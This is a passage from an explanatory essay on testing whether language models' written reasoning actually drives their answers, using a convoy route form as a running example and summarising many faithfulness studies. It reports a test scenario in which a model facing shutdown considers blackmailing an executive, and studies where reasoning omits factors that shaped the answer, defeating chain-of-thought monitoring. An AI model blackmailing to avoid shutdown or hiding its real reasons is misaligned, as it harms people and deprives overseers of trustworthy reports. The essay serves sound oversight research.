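A changed answer can also be misleading. The model might take an empty hazards entry for route B to mean that B has no hazards, and switch from A to B for that reason. The switch would then be a reaction to the gap, and would be little evidence of how the model used the original entry. Lanham and colleagues suggested that a similar effect lowered accuracy in their filler tests, since the model had probably seen few long rows of dots in training.

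A model can also make up for missing reasoning. The road reports are still in the request, so it may assess the hazards again from those. Basu and Chakraborty accept that their estimates are biased if a model recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and compensates. Hidden reasoning makes compensating easier. The hidden text may already contain the scores that were deleted from the visible form, or the model may be able to work them out again before it answers. The tester has to cut or switch off the hidden reasoning as well, or the test will cover only the visible copy.

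Even a well-run test may show only that the cases were easy. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated Lanham and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without reasoning on three families of open models. Some weak models gave the same answer both times because they favoured a particular answer letter. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the options, measuring how often a model still picked the same letter, and dividing the original score by that rate.

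The corrected score rose and fell with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation across models and tasks, compared with 2.5% before the correction. This measure of unused reasoning may therefore largely be identifying models that are good at the task. For a route form, though, a preference for the first letter is still a fault worth finding, because a model that recommends A whatever reasons it writes is not using those reasons.

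When bombs have closed route B and a landslide has blocked route C, any competent model can choose A before it writes anything. It might still compare the scores after writing them on the form, just as an officer who could add up fuel loads mentally may rely on a calculator. Lanham and colleagues found some evidence of this. On all eight sets of questions, the area over the curve was larger when they inserted an error into the reasoning than when they cut it short, so the model seems to have followed some reasoning that it didn't need.

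With no reasoning, system 1 gave its original recommendation on 164 of the 200 requests. On those, the test can't distinguish a system that ignores its scores from one that follows them to a conclusion it would have reached anyway. If a commander raised A's score to 5, only the system that ignores its scores would keep recommending A. More capable models will find more requests easy, so their answers with and without reasoning will tend to match more often, even if they use the fields as much as before. Rewarding a model in training simply for changing its answer after a cut would be risky, since the right answer to an easy request should stay the same.

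## What happens to the answer when an error is put into the reasoning?

A perturbation test puts an error into the reasoning rather than only removing some of it. The tester changes one step, deletes everything after it and has the model continue from there.

On the route form, a tester could change the hazards entry for route A from "no attacks in the past month" to "three roadside bombs in the past week" and delete the rest of the form. The model then rewrites the other hazards, the scores and the recommendation. If it scores A at 5 and recommends C, the error has affected the decision. If it scores A at 2 and recommends A, either it did not use the entry or it rejected the entry because the road reports mention no such bombs.

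Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, advise against pasting the whole altered form into a new message and asking for a recommendation. That method is simpler, but the new turn lets the model work out the answer again from the original question. A model that continues a half-written form has to write its next words straight after the error. The difference is only one of degree, since the model can still use the road reports.

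### Seven kinds of error

Jia and Mu ran the test on three small models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (harder reasoning tasks). They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, which left 7,691 for Gemma. They put the error a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning.

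Two kinds of error changed the mathematics, and the other five were misleading sentences. The table shows how often each kind led Gemma to a wrong final answer.

| Kind of error | What it does | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic change | Alters a number | 8.6% | – | – |
| Operation swap | Turns plus into minus, for example | 2.6% | – | – |
| Confidence injection | Asserts a wrong answer with certainty | – | 31.0% | 43.8% |
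| Wrong elimination | Rules out the right answer | – | 26.4% | 43.4% |
| Reversed logic | Flips a conclusion | – | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| False analogy | Adds a misleading comparison | – | 20.5% | 41.3% |
| Premise contradiction | Denies a fact | – | 8.5% | 32.4% |

Jia and Mu distinguish three outcomes. In one example, a girl has 5 apples. In the original step she buys 3 more and has 8, and in the altered step she buys 7 more and has 12. In a silent bypass, the model then writes that she has 8 apples, without comment. In self-correction, it points out that the number in the problem is 3, not 7. In error propagation, it writes that she has 12.

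| Gemma's results | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |

Errors propagated more often on the questions that Gemma found harder. If the pattern holds for route forms, the hazards and scores will tend to affect the recommendation when the choice is close, but not when one road is obviously the safest. Reading the form would then be least informative on easy requests. On hard ones, a reviewer could catch a mistake that affected the recommendation, but would have to do so before the staff acted on it.

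### Difficulty or the kind of error?

The GSM8K problems received only numerical errors and the other questions only misleading sentences, so perhaps numerical errors are just easier to shrug off. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations. They put misleading sentences into GSM8K problems and numerical errors into multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks. These are the rates of error propagation:

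| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading sentence | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Misleading sentences seldom worked on GSM8K either, so the rate there is low mostly because the problems are easy. Numerical errors propagated 16 times as often on the harder arithmetic. Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to all 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that this model explained, and the kind of error for 0.8%.

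Those percentages understate how much the kind of error matters. On multistep arithmetic, a changed number misled Gemma more than three times as often as a misleading sentence did. On two other BBH tasks, counting objects and evaluating true-or-false expressions, numerical errors misled it slightly less often than sentences did. An error seems to carry through to the answer most often when it changes something the model is calculating with. So a tester who adds a vague remark about the weather to the route form and sees no effect should also try changing a risk score.

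Jia and Mu's best-controlled comparison is within MMLU, where every subject had the same question format and the same five kinds of error. The share of errors that carried through to the answer ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma normally got 93% of questions right, to over 50% in college mathematics, where it normally got 36% right.

Lucky guesses could distort even this comparison. The questions have four options, so a model that gets 36% right must owe many of its right answers to luck, and almost any disturbance could turn a lucky guess into a wrong answer. Jia and Mu count every wrong final answer as error propagation. They did find that wrong continuations reused more of the error's words than bypassing ones did, but on MMLU the shares were only 3.8% and 1.9%. A better control is a sham edit, which rewords the step without changing its meaning. If sham edits also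 turned 30% of the right answers in college mathematics into wrong ones, most of the apparent propagation there would be ordinary instability.

The pattern held for Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma and had higher propagation rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% on the three sets. It did not hold for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. It normally got 38.5% of the GSM8K problems and 20.2% of the BBH questions right, yet errors propagated in 5.1% and 16.8% of cases.

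Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of self-checking the model learned in training. Another possibility is that they altered only the visible steps, which this model writes after its hidden reasoning. If the original hidden reasoning was still in the text, the model could have taken the answer from it. The same could happen when a tester changes only the visible hazards on a route form.

All three models have 9 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024 and early 2025. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but testers can still use the method.

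### Telling bypass from correction

A program can check whether a final answer is right, but telling a silent bypass from a self-correction requires interpreting the reasoning. Jia and Mu used a language model, Claude Haiku, as the judge. They then had it rejudge all 15,336 continuations with right answers under four differently worded sets of instructions. The share it labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the four wordings.

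Much of the disagreement concerns models that use the right value without mentioning the error. In one case, the inserted step evaluated "not(True)" as True, and Gemma then treated it as False. Gemma may have rejected the inserted step or never used it, and the text looks the same either way.

Two people labelled 500 of the continuations, agreeing 97.4% of the time, and mostly classified such cases as bypass. They reclassified 86 of the 119 continuations the study had counted as self-corrections, so the self-correction rates in the table are probably too high. They also found BBH answers that the scoring program had wrongly marked as incorrect. In a random sample of 60 continuations, their error propagation rates were 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BBH. Error propagation was still more common on harder questions, but the true BBH figure may be well below 40.9%.

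### Does an unchanged answer mean idle reasoning?

Suppose the tester adds the three false bombs to route A, and the model writes that the road reports mention no bombs there, scores A at 2 and recommends it. The recommendation is unchanged, but the model did use the entry, because it checked it against the reports and rejected it. Most commanders would prefer this system to one that accepts whatever the form contains, but a tester who took every unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning was unused would score this one lower.

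An unchanged answer is good evidence that the model didn't use its reasoning only if the model had no good reason to reject the error. If the error changes something the reports leave open, such as whether the convoy moves by day or night, the model can't reject it for contradicting the reports. A tester can also tell the model that the edit is a correction with a known right result, which turns the test into a check of whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

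In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini distinguishes following an error from rejecting it by asking the model for two answers, one that follows from the altered reasoning and one that it works out from scratch. If the model can follow the error on request but its ordinary answer stays the same, it evidently understood the altered step but did not rely on it.

The experiment covered 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model was tested on 30 problems, with the reasoning for each problem altered in four ways (wrong arithmetic, flipped logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step), for a total of 1,320 trials. Saffarini counted the reasoning as faithful in 56.1% of trials. About a fifth were clear failures, in which the written derivation did not determine the answer. The faithful share was 35% to 42% for the smallest models and 67% to 69% for the newest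 large ones.

Jia and Mu's results would suggest the opposite trend, since stronger models find the same problems easier and should need the text less. The most likely explanation is that Saffarini's test requires models to state the consequence of the altered reasoning, so it partly measures how well a model can work out what follows from an error. A high score would not guarantee that the model uses its own reasoning when nobody asks it to.

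Saffarini also asked the models whether an altered chain of thought contained an error. They detected the error in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% of trials without one. If models detect errors this rarely, they can't have produced many of the unchanged answers by correcting the error without saying so. In most of those cases, the model would not have used the altered step.

Saffarini's detection figures are surprisingly low, though. GPT-4.1, which Saffarini also tested, named the flawed step in 57.6% of whole solutions in Mittal and Arike's study. The difference must come from the problems, the alterations or the scoring. Apparent detection rose above 95% when the reasoning appeared under the headings "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3", because the task had become one of matching text. Saffarini warns other auditors about this in a companion paper, *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness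 for Trustworthy AI*. The labelled fields of a route form look much like numbered steps, so they could similarly inflate the results of a test of whether a system notices errors in a form.

Reasoning models are also poor at detecting edits to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that the models' accuracy was only very modest and that they struggled to identify what had changed. They were about as good at detecting edits to another model's reasoning as to their own. This makes it less likely that a model passes a perturbation test by recognizing that its reasoning was edited. It can still correct an error without recognizing the edit, since it only has to detect that a number is wrong.

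### When the text already states the answer

The effect of an error also depends on whether the surrounding text reveals the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) altered steps in worked GSM8K solutions and left the text after each error in place. These solutions normally end with a line such as "The answer is 24". For the small model Qwen 2.5-3B, errors in the first or middle third of the solution made almost no difference, while errors in the last third lowered accuracy from 97% to 21%.

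The model had mostly been copying the answer stated in the closing line, not relying on the last steps. When Garcia removed that line and altered the last third of the reasoning again, accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%. Accuracy was 40% with correct steps and a wrong closing line, and 95% with wrong steps and a correct closing line.

Larger models copied the wrong answer less often. When the reasoning had correct steps but ended in a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-7B followed that answer every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time.

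Cutting the text after the error removes a recommendation in the closing line, but a form can also state its recommendation earlier. If the assumptions field ends with "so route A looks best" and the tester alters only the hazards, the model may copy A from the assumptions, and the hazards will look unused. The inserted error can also make a field look used when the model is only copying an answer stated in the error. Confidence injection, which asserts a wrong answer outright, misled Gemma on 31.0% of MMLU questions, while denying a fact misled it on 8.5%. Some of what Jia and Mu count as propagation may therefore be copying. A false hazard is a better test of a route form than the sentence "Route C is clearly the safest", which gives the model an answer to copy.

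### Where in the reasoning do errors matter most?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the effect of an error on the model's confidence. They altered a step, cut the text after it and had the model answer at once. Their starting point is LD, the margin by which the model's score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one, divided by the usual spread of the model's scores so that different models are comparable. They then calculate

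NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|,

where "clean" refers to the full original reasoning and "corrupt" to the altered and shortened version. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50, meaning that the model became more confident without the correct reasoning.

Ye and colleagues tested three models on 100 examples each of bracket matching, logic puzzles about invented categories, and GSM8K. They define the "reasoning horizon" as the step, excluding the first, where an error has the greatest average effect.

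| Model | NLDD, logic | NLDD, GSM8K | Horizon, logic (16 steps) | Horizon, GSM8K (8 steps) | Horizon, brackets (12 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 | 11 | 6 | 9 |

Gemma got 99% of the logic puzzles right. Altering and cutting its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer, so its accuracy on these puzzles did not depend on the written steps.

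Ye and colleagues conclude that the horizon falls consistently at 70% to 85% of the chain and that later steps contribute little or do harm. In their table, however, the horizons range from 63% to 100%, and for two models on the logic puzzles the last step mattered most, so there were no later steps that could show a decline. Every set of averages also has a highest point, so finding one is not evidence of a general limit. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the chain also makes small effects hard to interpret. For example, a small effect at step 6 could mean that the model made little use of that step, or that steps 1 to 5 had already settled the answer.

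Both studies tested Gemma on GSM8K. Errors lowered its confidence margin by 61.5% on average in Ye and colleagues' test but produced a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time in Jia and Mu's. These results are compatible because a margin can shrink by 61.5% and still favour the right answer. More importantly, Jia and Mu let Gemma go on writing, so it could redo the sum, whereas Ye and colleagues made it answer immediately. The number of fields between an altered entry and the recommendation could matter in the same way. If the error is in the first hazard, the model still has several entries in which to go back to the reports, but an error in the last score leaves it little room to recover.

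But a longer continuation also contains more steps that the error can affect. Jia and Mu found that propagation fell from 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning to 22.5% for errors three quarters through. It was 19.7% when one or two steps remained and 41.0% when nine or more did. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that later steps had higher True-Thinking Scores on average, but they made the model answer immediately after each step. Whether early or late reasoning appears to matter more therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter collects the answer, so altering each field in turn is a better test than relying on a rule about position.

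Zhao and colleagues' scores also varied widely. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged about 0.03, and only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3. In an earlier account, Zhao, Sun and colleagues argue that this counts against the idea that harder problems produce more faithful reasoning, which is close to what Jia and Mu found.

The two findings are compatible. Jia and Mu tested whether one error could make an answer wrong, while Zhao and colleagues measured how many steps had an effect when altered slightly. A long solution to a hard problem may depend on only ten of its 200 steps, so that an error in any of those ten makes the answer wrong even though the other 190 are unnecessary.

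Even a written self-check may not affect the answer. The earlier account reports scores below 0.005 for about 12% of one model's self-checking steps and 21% of another's. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers that came before a self-check but left the check correct. The model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer. If a route form says "checked against the road reports: no change", the recommendation may still not depend on the check.

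### Steps the model would have written itself

Inserted errors may also reveal little about how a model uses its own reasoning, because the model might never have written them. Gemma, for example, would never spontaneously write that the Golgi apparatus is the main site of energy production in a cell. Researchers call such text off-policy, as opposed to on-policy text, which the model could plausibly have written at that point.

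Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid off-policy text by resampling. They take a sentence S from a chain of thought and have the model continue 100 times from just after it. They then go back to just before the sentence and have the model continue another 100 times, writing a new sentence T in its place. They keep only the runs in which T means something different from S, and compare the final answers:

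importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ].

Here p(A) is the distribution of answers with the original sentence, p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution with a different sentence in its place, and D_KL measures how much the two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical.

The method changed which sentences looked important. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model and made it answer, calculations had the largest effect. Under resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more. A calculation can be necessary for the answer and still rank low under resampling, because the model would do the same calculation once it had chosen the plan. The results come mainly from one 14-billion-parameter model and 20 solutions to ten mathematics problems.

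In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared resampling with inserted text, using a scenario in which an AI system is about to be shut down and has information it could use to blackmail an executive. They added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern to the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or other runs, had close to no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The sentences written by hand often read as out of place, and the model ignored or soon overrode them.

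Macar and colleagues also dealt with deleted reasons that reappear. If a tester deletes the bombs from route B's hazards, the model may mention them again when it justifies B's score, and the deletion will seem to have had no effect. They therefore resample repeatedly until the deleted idea stays out of all the later text. Statements about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival takes precedence, disappeared after one to four attempts and had a negligible effect on the decision to blackmail, although someone reading the text would probably have taken self-preservation for the motive. Plans were harder to remove and had a larger effect on the decision.

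Resampling takes a lot of compute, at 100 continuations per sentence, and it works only where the model's own text varies. If the reports clearly describe two bombs on route B, all 100 versions of the hazards entry will probably mention them, so the tester will have nothing to compare and will have to write the alternative by hand.

Inserted text can have a strong effect. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes a robot-control model that writes its reasoning before it moves. Naming the wrong object in that reasoning lowered the model's success rate by 20.8 percentage points, even though the instruction was correct. When the instruction named the wrong object, supplying correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the lost success.

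Many systems will also receive off-policy text in use. Jia and Mu point out that models increasingly continue from text they did not write, such as search results, the output of other programs and reasoning that a person has edited. Resampling suits a tester who wants to know whether the model's own hazards entry influenced its recommendation. But a hand edit is closer to what happens when a commander learns that the bridge on route A is damaged and types in something the model would never have written from the road reports.

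## Does the answer follow when a completed field is corrected or changed?

An error in free text can have several reasonable consequences, so a tester can't always say what the model should have answered. A template removes that doubt if the instructions include a rule that turns the fields into a decision, because each edit to the fields then implies one right answer. On the route form, raising A's score from 2 to 5 should move the recommendation to C, so staying with A or switching to B would be wrong.

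An answer-dependence check uses edits like this one. The tester changes a field so that it implies a known new answer, deletes the recommendation, and has the model write it again. A useful set of edits for the route form would be:

| Edit | Scores for A, B, C | Right recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 3 | A |
| Raise A to 5 | 5, 4, 3 | C |
| Lower B to 1 | 2, 1, 3 | B |
| Lower C to 1 | 2, 4, 1 | C |
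| Lower A to 1 | 1, 4, 3 | A |
| Reword "narrow bridge" | 2, 4, 3 | A |

One edit is not enough to test whether the answer follows the field, because a model that drops road A whenever the form looks odd, then picks one of the other roads at random, would pass the first edit half the time. It would fail the last two edits, where the recommendation should stay the same.

*HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of legal and financial reasoning, pairs its edits in a similar way. Each of its 250 cases has one change of fact that alters the correct decision and one that does not. Because these edits change the facts in the input and not the model's reasoning, they show whether the model's answers respond to the facts but not how it reached those answers.

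If the decision is a number, the tester can also check whether it changes by the right amount. *EDIT* (2026), a study of automated grading, changes the marking scheme, has the model grade the same student's answer again, and divides the size of the change in the model's mark by the size of the change the new scheme requires. A ratio of 1 is ideal. But the ratio ignores direction, so a model that took off two marks when it should have added two would also get 1. A model that suddenly gives a mark of zero can also distort the ratio, and *EDIT* reports those cases separately.

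The assumptions field has no such rule. If a planner deletes "the weather stays dry", the right road depends on which routes flood, so experienced planners would have to agree on the answer before the test.

### Editing a model's own checklist

Somov and colleagues ran answer-dependence checks on 12 open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. In each of their four tasks, a fixed rule connects the reasoning field to the decision.

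| Task | Reasoning field | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A checklist of points in a student's chemistry answer, each marked true or false | A grade, equal to the number of points marked true |
| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers to questions about a claim | Supported or refuted |
| TabFact | A query over a table | The query's result, true or false |
| CRUXEval | A line-by-line record of the variables in a short program | The program's output |

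In one chemistry case, a student explained why removing a fifth electron from a silicon atom takes far more energy than removing a fourth. Qwen3-8B correctly marked seven of the eight points true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one of the seven to false, left the question and the student's answer in place, and had the model write only the grade. It correctly wrote 6.

When a model filled in the field wrongly, Somov and colleagues replaced it with the correct version. In one case, Qwen3-8B gave a student a grade of 6, then gave a 2 when it received the correct checklist, which had two true entries. They say the model's first checklist supported the 6, but only four of its entries were true, so the first grade had not followed the checklist.

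They score the models in two ways. Let m̂ be the field the model wrote, ŷ its decision, m* the edited field and ŷ* the decision after the edit. Let r(m) be the decision that the rule gives for field m. Consistency before editing is the share of the N cases in which the model's decision matches its own field:

consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[ r(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Strong faithfulness requires the decision to match the field both before and after the edit:

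strong faithfulness = (1/N) Σ 1[ r(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ and r(m*ᵢ) = ŷ*ᵢ ].

Suppose the scores and the recommendation agree on 90 of 100 route forms, and the recommendation follows the edit on 60 of those 90. Consistency is then 90% and strong faithfulness is 60%. The 30-point gap comes from the 30 forms where the recommendation agreed with the original scores but did not follow the edit.

The gap between consistency and strong faithfulness averaged about 18 to 24 points on three of the four tasks. Consistency averaged 63% and strong faithfulness 46% for the chemistry grades, compared with 70% and 46% for the fact-checking verdicts. So when a fact-checking verdict had matched its checklist, it failed to follow the edit about a third of the time. The gap was smaller on TabFact, mainly because so few verdicts had matched their queries.

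The averages hide large differences between models. On chemistry, Qwen3-32B fell from 85% to 75%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 28% to 5%. Some of the lowest scores probably come from output that the scoring program could not use. For example, Llama-3.2-3B had a consistency of 0% on TabFact, where guessing would match a valid query about half the time.

Putting an error into a correct field also changed the models' decisions more reliably than correcting a wrong field did. This is a problem for a commander, who edits a form mainly to correct it. The difference may be partly because the corrections all came from cases the model had already got wrong, which were probably harder.

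As with inserted errors, a model may have a good reason to ignore an edit. The standard prompt did not include any notice that someone might change the checklist, and a grader that sees "false" next to a point the student clearly made may reasonably rely on the student's answer instead. On the route form, a fair edit to A's score would also change the hazards entry and explain that a flood has damaged the bridge since the reports came in. The model would then have little reason to keep recommending A.

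### Instructions and training

In one prompt, Somov and colleagues warned the model that somebody might have altered the field and told it to follow the field wherever the field contradicted the original material. In a stronger version, they called the field "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and added that the model would be judged only on following it.

With the stronger version, strong faithfulness rose on average by about 3 points on chemistry and 6 on fact-checking. Several of the larger models gained much more on fact-checking, including Qwen3-32B, which rose from 50% to 76%, and Llama-3.1-70B, which rose from 59% to 75%. But Qwen3-8B fell from 31% to 21%, and Qwen3-235B from 10% to 1%. Qwen3-235B's accuracy also fell from 40% to zero. There are only two possible verdicts, so even guessing would get some right, and the model most likely stopped giving verdicts in a usable form.

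The researchers also trained two models by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to give the preferred one. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edited field and the other kept the original decision. The table gives strong faithfulness under the ordinary prompt, with the strongest instructions, and after training.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: ordinary | Instructions | Training | Llama-3.1-8B: ordinary | Instructions | Training |
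|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 52% | 63% | 73% | 27% | 17% | 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 31% | 21% | 29% | 26% | 35% | 29% |
| TabFact | 19% | 19% | 26% | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| CRUXEval | 30% | 30% | 37% | 22% | 25% | 34% |

Training worked better than instructions overall, but most of the gains were modest even though the training rewarded the behaviour the test measures. Llama's gain on CRUXEval is uncertain because its results varied widely between training runs.

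Qwen3-8B's result on fact-checking is the most worrying. Training raised its accuracy from 63% to 92% and its consistency from 72% to 93%, but its strong faithfulness fell from 31% to 29%. After training, changing a checklist would have left the verdict unchanged about as often as before. Anyone who checked only whether the verdicts were right and agreed with the checklists would have missed this and concluded that training had fixed the model.

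### What does handing the field to a program prove?

The most effective remedy was to have a small program produce the final answer instead of the model. The model filled in the checklist as before, then passed it to the program, which counted the true entries and returned the grade. In the other tasks, similar programs worked out the verdict, ran the query or produced the output. The gap fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and task. The main exceptions were small models that had difficulty passing the checklist on correctly, such as Gemma-2-2B, which still had a gap of 26 points on chemistry.

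Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original failure occurred because the models had trouble applying the rule to the edited field. That is plausible for TabFact's queries but less so for chemistry, where the model only has to count up to eight. In fact-checking, the written instructions don't specify how the yes-or-no answers combine into a verdict, so some models may not have known the rule.

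But besides helping with the arithmetic, the program removes the decision field, so the model can only copy the checklist it was given and cannot write a grade of its own. The gap would therefore close whether the model had been unable to apply the rule or had been ignoring the field. Somov and colleagues interpret the result in opposite ways on different tasks. On CRUXEval, they take the improvement to confirm that the larger Qwen models had been bypassing the record of variables and working out the answer from the code instead.

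Hiding the input would separate the two explanations better. If a model grades correctly from the checklist alone but returns to its old grade when it can also see the student's answer, it can apply the rule but is grading directly from the answer instead. On the route form, a tester could show the model only the three scores and the rule. Almost any current model could pick the lowest score, so if a model ignored the scores once the road reports were visible again, difficulty would be an unlikely explanation.

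Forcing the decision through the field can also lower accuracy. With the program, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on fact-checking and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, but barely changed on chemistry. Some of the fall may come from badly formed requests to the program. The rest suggests that the models had often written a faulty query or record but reached the right answer some other way, which they could not do once the decision depended entirely on the field.

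If a program chooses the road with the lowest score, the recommendation is certain to follow the scores. The organisation still has to check whether the scores are accurate and whether they depend on the hazards listed above them.

These results come from open-weight models that answered immediately, without hidden reasoning. A model that can reason before it answers might apply the rule more reliably, or it might reread the road reports and disregard the edit. The size of the gap in a current commercial system is therefore unknown, though the check is easy enough for a user to run.

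### Keeping the field and changing the input

A recommendation can follow every edit to the scores and still depend on something else. For example, the model may follow the scores when they are far apart but recommend the colonel's preferred route when two routes score about the same. To check for this, the tester reverses the answer-dependence check by keeping the completed fields fixed and changing the input. The tester might delete the remark that the colonel likes route A, or change it to say route C, and have the model write the recommendation again with the same hazards and scores.

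When the fields are held fixed, any change in the recommendation is a direct effect of the remark, meaning it does not pass through the fields. The total effect is the change when the model can also rewrite the fields. Comparing the two shows how much of the remark's influence is direct.

The tester has to choose the change carefully. If the new road reports describe three bombs on route A while the form still gives A a score of 2, a model that switches to C has probably noticed that the score is out of date, and most commanders would want it to switch. A remark that should not affect the answer once the scores are in place makes a cleaner test.

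In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, as agents that had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The agent received announcements that a file's lock had changed, but had to work out from the history whether it was now open or shut. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% with reasoning.

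The researchers then gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value. The agent acted on that reasoning, even though its own history contradicted it. When they kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the action changed in at most two of the pairs they compared. In this task, the history had almost no effect on the action except through the reasoning, probably because the state of a lock is hard to see at a glance.

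However, editing a single stated fact had almost no effect on the answer when the later conclusions were left in place. Leftover scores can similarly hide the effect of changing a hazard.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt from one decision with most of the reasoning from another. The agent's preferred action agreed with the reasoning in 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of matched pairs. The reasoning had more influence than the prompt, but the prompt still affected the action.

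*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence about when a model uses the input. It estimates how much each part of a text influences the parts after it. The models relied less on the input as they developed their reasoning, then relied on it more again as they reached an answer. The paper interprets this as the model checking its answer against the question. If the same pattern holds on a template, the road reports would regain influence just as the model writes its recommendation.

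A completed field can also have too much influence. Mouseli and Moayedi looked at cases where the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and then received an announcement that its lock had changed. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases. It did so in 10 cases when its earlier notes were removed, and in 21 when it kept the notes but reasoned again before acting. If a new report arrives after the route form is complete, the staff should therefore have the model redo the hazards and scores, because a recommendation that follows the old ones may name the wrong road.

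A model also does not always make good use of correct information that someone else supplies. In the same experiments, an accurate table of every file's lock and location did not give the agent the same benefit as its own reasoning.

### Influence that passes through the field unseen

Even when the direct effect is small, the fields can leave out something that mattered. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patients' records and studied cases where the model had almost no chance of reaching the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. They then removed one item from the record at a time.

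If the model gives the right diagnosis with probability p₁ when the item is present and p₀ when it is absent, then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the right diagnoses must have depended on the item. With probabilities of 50% and 40%, for instance, R is 20%. The averages were 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a query about thyroxine treatment. Yet the chains of thought almost never used either item as a reason.

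Bürger and colleagues tested whether the item affected the answer directly, bypassing the reasoning. They took chains of thought written without the item, froze them at the point where the answer had settled, and put the item back into the record. The direct effect was only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore passed through the reasoning, although it was seldom acknowledged there.

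The same thing could happen on the route form. Suppose the colonel's preference leads the model to describe the bridge on route A slightly more favorably and to score it 2 instead of 4. The recommendation then follows the scores, so it passes the answer-dependence check, and removing the colonel's remark while keeping the scores fixed doesn't change the recommendation. To detect the colonel's influence, the tester has to remove the remark, have the model fill in the whole form again several times, and see whether A's score rises.

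### Measuring the flow of information

Editing forms by hand takes time, and each edit has to suit the task. Jia and colleagues looked for measures that would work on any task. They quantified sufficiency, completeness and necessity, their three conditions for faithful reasoning.

To measure sufficiency, they use a separate reference model to calculate H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer A given the chain of thought C, so that the system under test is not used to evaluate its own reasoning. Lower values indicate greater sufficiency.

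The next two measures block part of the text. A language model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and researchers can switch off particular connections. Blocking the answer's view of the prompt P leaves it to depend on the chain of thought, and blocking its view of the chain of thought leaves the prompt. Jia and colleagues measure how far each change shifts the probabilities of the possible answers:

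direct effect = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ]

necessity = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ].

If hiding the road reports hardly changes the probabilities of A, B and C, the scores already contained the information the model needed. The model needed the scores if hiding them changes the probabilities a lot.

The last pair of measures uses gradients, which describe how much a tiny change in the model's internal representation of a token would affect its answer. Let gₜ be the size of the gradient for token t. The share of the total that falls on the prompt is

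Σ gₜ over the prompt / Σ gₜ over the prompt, reasoning and answer,

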